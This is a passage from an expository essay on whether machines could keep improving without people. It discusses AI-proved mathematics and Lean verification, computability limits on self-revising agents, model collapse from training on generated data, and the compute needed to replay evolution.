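Even within mathematics, results are less reliable when no program has checked them. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October, none of them formalised in Lean, after someone found a sign error. The company's announcement that month also included a proposed existence proof for the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Lean had checked the results in mathematics and computer science, but this proof went to physicists, including a Nobel laureate, for review.

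Ashby suggested searching in a model when testing the real thing is too slow. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams worked out with pencil and paper where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune within months. Searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. But a search can also exploit a model's mistakes, as happened with Feldt's evolved aircraft brakes. In medicine, for example, the final test is still what happens to patients, which can take years.

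A slow test favours people less than it may seem to, because they have to wait for the results too. The machine can no longer run millions of quick trials, so both have to rely on what they already know. Where people judge the work by taste or reputation rather than by a test, the limits of their judgement apply again.

### Choosing what is worth doing

All the mathematical results in the table answered questions that people had already asked. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Choosing problems can matter as much as solving them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz notes that once people knew which problems the new model had solved, they could get other models to solve some of them too. Those models could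 have found the proofs earlier if someone had asked them to.

Evidence from November suggests that a model that can solve such problems may still be poor at judging which ones are within reach. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave an effort of this kind a 0.05% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Human forecasters also did badly. A week before the announcement, the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035. In this case, the machine had not surpassed people at judging what to attempt.

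There are signs of a more modest ability to pick out results worth reporting that nobody requested, within a subject that a person chose. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it found a different result about the zeta function, on which the hypothesis is based. It offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A February research roundup from Anthropic argues that evaluation will have to move from solving problems to asking which ones to solve. In a later test, the company found that its models seldom improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already a strong choice.

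Researchers can test some of these choices. A laboratory could let a machine pick half of its projects and people pick the rest, then compare which half produced more. The machine's half could produce more even though the machine depends on people. The comparison would take years, and the laboratory would have to decide what counts as producing more.

That decision can't turn out right or wrong the way a prediction can. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics doubted that anyone could be fully certain of the proof. The Lean community certified the proof the day after the association wrote this, which largely removes the doubt. But the association's main complaint was that AI companies value technical validity above clarity and understanding, and a proof checker can't determine whether mathematics is worth doing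 for the theorems or for the understanding.

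## Limits that would remain without people

A machine that chose its own problems, judged its own results and maintained its own hardware would need nothing from people, but it might still stop improving. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many AI researchers expected this. They called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", because programs such as EURISKO did well at first and then stalled.

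Hall asks whether there is a level of ability above which a learner can improve without limit, and whether people have reached it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee. Individual people also level off as they mature, but the scientific community seems different because it has repeatedly replaced its own basic assumptions. Hall concludes that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like the whole scientific community.

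This is a good argument against a limit that applies only to machines, but it doesn't show that science has no limit, and science has always drawn on experiments as well as thought. So for any proposed limit on machines, it matters whether the limit also applies to people.

### What self-revision cannot compute

No fixed program can solve the halting problem for all programs. Chien-Ping Lu's *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* explains why a program can't get round this limit by rewriting itself. A fixed program can store the self-revising program's code as data and carry out each of its steps, including changes to the part that makes the changes. If the self-revising program always reached the right answer, the fixed one would too, which is impossible. The same limit applies to the Gödel machine.

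This leaves plenty of room for practical improvement. In one of Lu's examples, an agent can solve every case of a problem from the start, but only slowly. It stores more and more of the answers, so the range of cases it can solve quickly grows for ever.

Outside information can extend what a machine can compute, but a finite stock, such as a training set, is not enough, because a programmer could have written the same data into the original program. A permanent connection to something that could tell whether any given program halts would be enough, even if the machine's code never changed. Nobody has shown that people could play this role. Lu proves that any finite list of answers fits some computable rule, so no finite test could show it.

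People may matter more as a source of facts that the machine cannot find elsewhere. Suppose someone privately chooses one of two goals and leaves no trace of the choice. No amount of self-improvement can guarantee that the machine picks the right one. A single truthful message about the choice solves the problem permanently.

### When a learner can dismiss its teacher

Lu also asks when a learner can know that it no longer needs its teacher. In one example, the teacher has a secret rule that gives every whole number a 0 or a 1. The rule picks out some of the number's last three binary digits and gives a 1 if an odd number of them are ones. The learner knows all this except which digits the rule uses, so there are eight possible rules. Two of them are:

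| Number | Last three binary digits | Rule A: uses the last two digits | Rule B: uses only the first of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, the answers fit both rules. The question about 6 adds no information, because under all eight rules its answer follows from the answers for 3 and 5. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 tests each digit separately. The learner then knows the answer for every whole number, can prove that it does, and no longer needs the teacher. No method can always identify the rule with fewer than three questions, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four rules.

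The proof depends on knowing what kind of rule the teacher uses. Without that knowledge, no program can always work out which questions would be enough. Suppose one rule gives every number a 0, and another gives the number *n* a 1 only if a certain computation stops within *n* steps. The answers to a list of questions guaranteed to expose any difference between these rules would also show whether the computation ever stops.

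A learner without such a guarantee has to rely on tests, which can be misleading. In one of Lu's experiments, a learner went on without its teacher once its predictions on a sample stopped changing. In 193 of 600 trials, its error rate was still above 2% at that point. People face the same problem, since a theory that has passed every test so far can still be wrong.

### Complexity in a closed system

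The mathematician Gregory Chaitin applied computability theory to evolution. His essay in Inference describes a random walk through possible programs, in which a mutation survives only if it makes the program fitter. In one version, a program is fitter if it names a larger number, and the target is the largest number that any *N*-bit program can name. Blind guessing takes time exponential in *N*, while choosing the best mutations by hand takes time proportional to *N*. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) puts the time for random evolution at roughly *N*². If *N* is 100, ignoring constants, that is about 100 steps with hand-picked mutations, 10,000 with random evolution and 10³⁰ with guessing.

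The model in Chaitin's *Life as Evolving Software* has to determine whether each mutated program will ever stop, so it would have to solve the halting problem. The paper has a section on this "hidden use of oracles", an oracle being an imaginary source of such answers. The model therefore shows how well random variation can work when those answers are always available, but not how a machine could obtain them.

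*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) examines how complexity can grow when a system follows fixed rules from a fixed start. The rules, the start and the number of steps are enough to describe the system's state at any point. Writing the number one trillion takes 40 binary digits, so after a trillion steps the shortest description of the state is only about 40 bits longer than that of the original system, apart from a small constant.

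Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also use measures of complexity that give random noise a low score. They prove that this kind of complexity cannot keep growing steadily if a program can work out when the system will be well adapted to its surroundings. That program, together with a count of the earlier adapted states, would give a short description of each later one. Steady growth therefore requires behaviour that no general method can predict. Ordinary programs can behave this way, but the example the paper gives is Chaitin's system, which needs an oracle.

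The 40-bit limit applies only to a sealed system. Brains take in information from outside, and so does a machine with a camera, which can receive millions of bits a second. A short description can also imply a great deal of useful knowledge. Perfect play in Go follows from a page of rules, but nobody has had enough computing power to work it out.

### Uses that no list contains

Like Landgrebe and Smith, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, believe that organisms do things no algorithm can. Their argument is about finding new uses for things:

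1. General intelligence requires an ability to notice and exploit new uses.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only combine, and draw conclusions from, the categories with which it started.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a truly new use, and evolution inside a computer can never be open-ended.

The second step is convincing. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners, but knowing that it makes a good paperweight does not show that it can crack coconuts. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) go further and argue that mathematicians cannot apply set theory to such uses at all.

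But a machine can find a use for an object without a complete list of uses. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. They accept that it might find the answer through random movements, but object that it could not know that discovering the block's hard corner was progress and pushing the block to the left was not. This difficulty, which also arose for EQU in Avida, makes the search slow but not impossible. Natural selection has no foresight either, yet Lenski's bacteria began feeding on the citrate around them after more than 30,000 generations.

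*Emergence of Organisms*, an earlier paper by Roli and Kauffman, contains an example that counts against the conclusion. A floor-sweeping robot hits an obstacle and dents its aluminium body. The dent happens to fit bumps in the floor near the recharging sockets, so the robot now reaches the sockets faster. If robots could inherit such dents, selection would spread this one, even though no one had listed its use beforehand.

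For the third step, Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm to LEGO bricks, which fit together only in certain ways. A person with a cutter and sticky tape can make parts that were never in the box. But a program that represents the plastic instead of whole bricks can cut it too. A robot's basic categories might be only camera images and motor commands, and anything it could do with an engine block is some sequence of motor commands. People are similarly limited to nerve signals and muscle movements. Thompson's evolved circuit used physical effects between its cells that he could not fully explain.

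Avida's organisms can use a new source of food only if the program's designers made that source usable. This is a fair criticism, but chemistry likewise determined what Lenski's bacteria could eat. If new combinations of old parts don't count as new, then a living cell doesn't either, since its elements are also found in rocks and air.

Roli and colleagues extend the argument to mathematics. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch, and say such insights are not algorithmic. Language models have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Roli and colleagues' general reply to such cases is that a program's output can surprise people and still follow from its code. But if a program can find the proofs without insight, its lack of insight does not limit which proofs it can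 find.

They also think their argument applies to programs that learn from data, because designers choose what to reward, but they allow that machines built from living cells might escape it. They consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a good imitation by observation, and reply that their account of organisms explains more. That may be a good reason to prefer their account, but a difference that never affected what a machine did could not limit what the machine could achieve.

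*Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a robotics review, takes the opposite view. It argues that when a macaque uses a rock as a hammer, the idea must be computable from the animal's memories, so a robot could have it too. A later paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, restates the case against algorithms in terms of how organisms pick out what is relevant to their own goals. But a goal supplied by someone else can also make things relevant. If someone tells a robot to open coconuts, hard corners are relevant to that task, whether or not the robot cares about them.

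### Learning from one's own output

A machine without people would also have to produce its own training material. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can deteriorate when each learns from the output of the one before, a decline called *model collapse*. Rare things disappear from the output first, and eventually it has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

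Suppose 1 in 100 sentences mentions a rare bird. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 100 sentences, and the next model is trained only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives the bird a probability of zero, and no later model mentions it. The chance that the bird has disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations and more than 80% after ten. Eventually, either every sentence mentions the bird or none does, and the second outcome is 99 times as likely. Biologists call the same process in small populations genetic drift. It happens without selection, because no step in the process tests whether a sentence is true or useful.

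Shumailov and colleagues had a small language model continue passages from Wikipedia, trained the next model on the results, and repeated this. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

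The outcome depends heavily on whether new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases using a simple model that predicts a quantity from *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* examples with noise of variance σ². The expected error after the first round is *E* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), and after *n* rounds it is:

- *nE* if each round's data replace the earlier data;
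- *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if all the data accumulate.

| Rounds | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *E* | *E* |
| 10 | 10*E* | 1.55*E* |
| 100 | 100*E* | 1.63*E* |
| No limit | grows for ever | stays below 1.65*E* |

The second sum stays small because round *n* contributes only 1/*n* of the data, and squaring the error reduces the effect of that round's noise to 1/*n*². The team found a similar contrast in language models trained on children's stories and in models of molecules. With pictures of faces, the error still rose when data accumulated, but much more slowly.

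Keeping old data therefore prevents collapse but does not improve the model. The error in the table never falls below its first value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. To improve, the loop needs a source of information about which outputs are good.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. When an outside verifier rejected poor images, the digits became about as clear as those from a model trained on 60,000 real ones. Without the verifier, the digits degenerated. Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the learner's estimate ends up matching the verifier's. If the verifier is biased, early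 gains stall and may reverse.

A stricter verifier can produce worse results. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a verifier that measures errors exactly and accepts answers within a chosen distance of the truth. When that distance is small compared with the random variation in the answers, halving it can cut the inherited squared error to about a sixteenth. But it also roughly halves the number of accepted examples, and the total error can rise if too few remain. Under suitable conditions, the original error still shrinks by a constant factor in every round.

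A proof checker such as Lean comes close to this ideal verifier and checks proofs without a person judging each one. A model that criticises its own text has no such verifier. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that this kind of self-correction usually stops helping within a few rounds, because the model judges its own work unreliably.

People form a loop of this kind too, since children learn language from a previous generation that learned it the same way. Such a loop does not have to collapse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model in which generations that learn from one another's output can settle on a structured language. People also check much of what they pass on against the world. For example, they stop using recipes that make them ill. A machine with instruments could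 test its beliefs in the same way.

### The cost of repeating evolution

A machine could in principle start from nothing, as life did, and let selection do everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). To repeat the evolution of nervous systems in one year, they calculated, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for AI forecasts gives a single total, which is easier to work through:

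1. On average, about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time.
2. Most were tiny, so an average nervous system did about as much computing as a small worm's, or 10⁴ operations a second.
3. Together they did 10²⁵ operations a second.
4. This went on for about a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds.

The product is about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, which Cotra rounds to 10⁴¹. An Nvidia Blackwell chip, a type widely used for AI in 2026, performs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A million of them, about the scale of the largest data centres, would need more than a trillion years to do 10⁴¹ operations. A hundred million would still need about 13 billion years, nearly the age of the universe. Roman Yampolskiy, in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), also blames the amount of computation required for the failure to evolve substantial software from scratch without human help.

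A designed search may need far fewer resources than evolution did. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as resistance to disease. Animals can take years to reproduce, and a clever one may die by accident before it does. A designer can reward useful intermediate skills, test candidates in seconds and keep the best ones in an archive. Copies of a program can also start with everything the original learned, which animals cannot inherit through their genes. AlphaGo Zero went from no skill to superhuman play in days, although Go is far simpler than the environment in which people evolved.

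Training a leading language model takes something like 10²⁷ operations, about a hundred trillion times fewer than Cotra's figure. But the model learns from human writing, which is a product of evolution and thousands of years of culture. A machine that kept this text would not have to repeat the process that produced it, even if every person disappeared. Only a machine that had neither people nor their past contributions would need anything like Cotra's figure.

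The computation required could also exceed the estimates. Cotra's calculation counts the computation done by nervous systems but not what it would take to simulate the world around them. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Even if intelligent life appeared on only one suitable planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still see that evolution had succeeded there. A machine that repeated the process once might therefore produce nothing more intelligent than worms.
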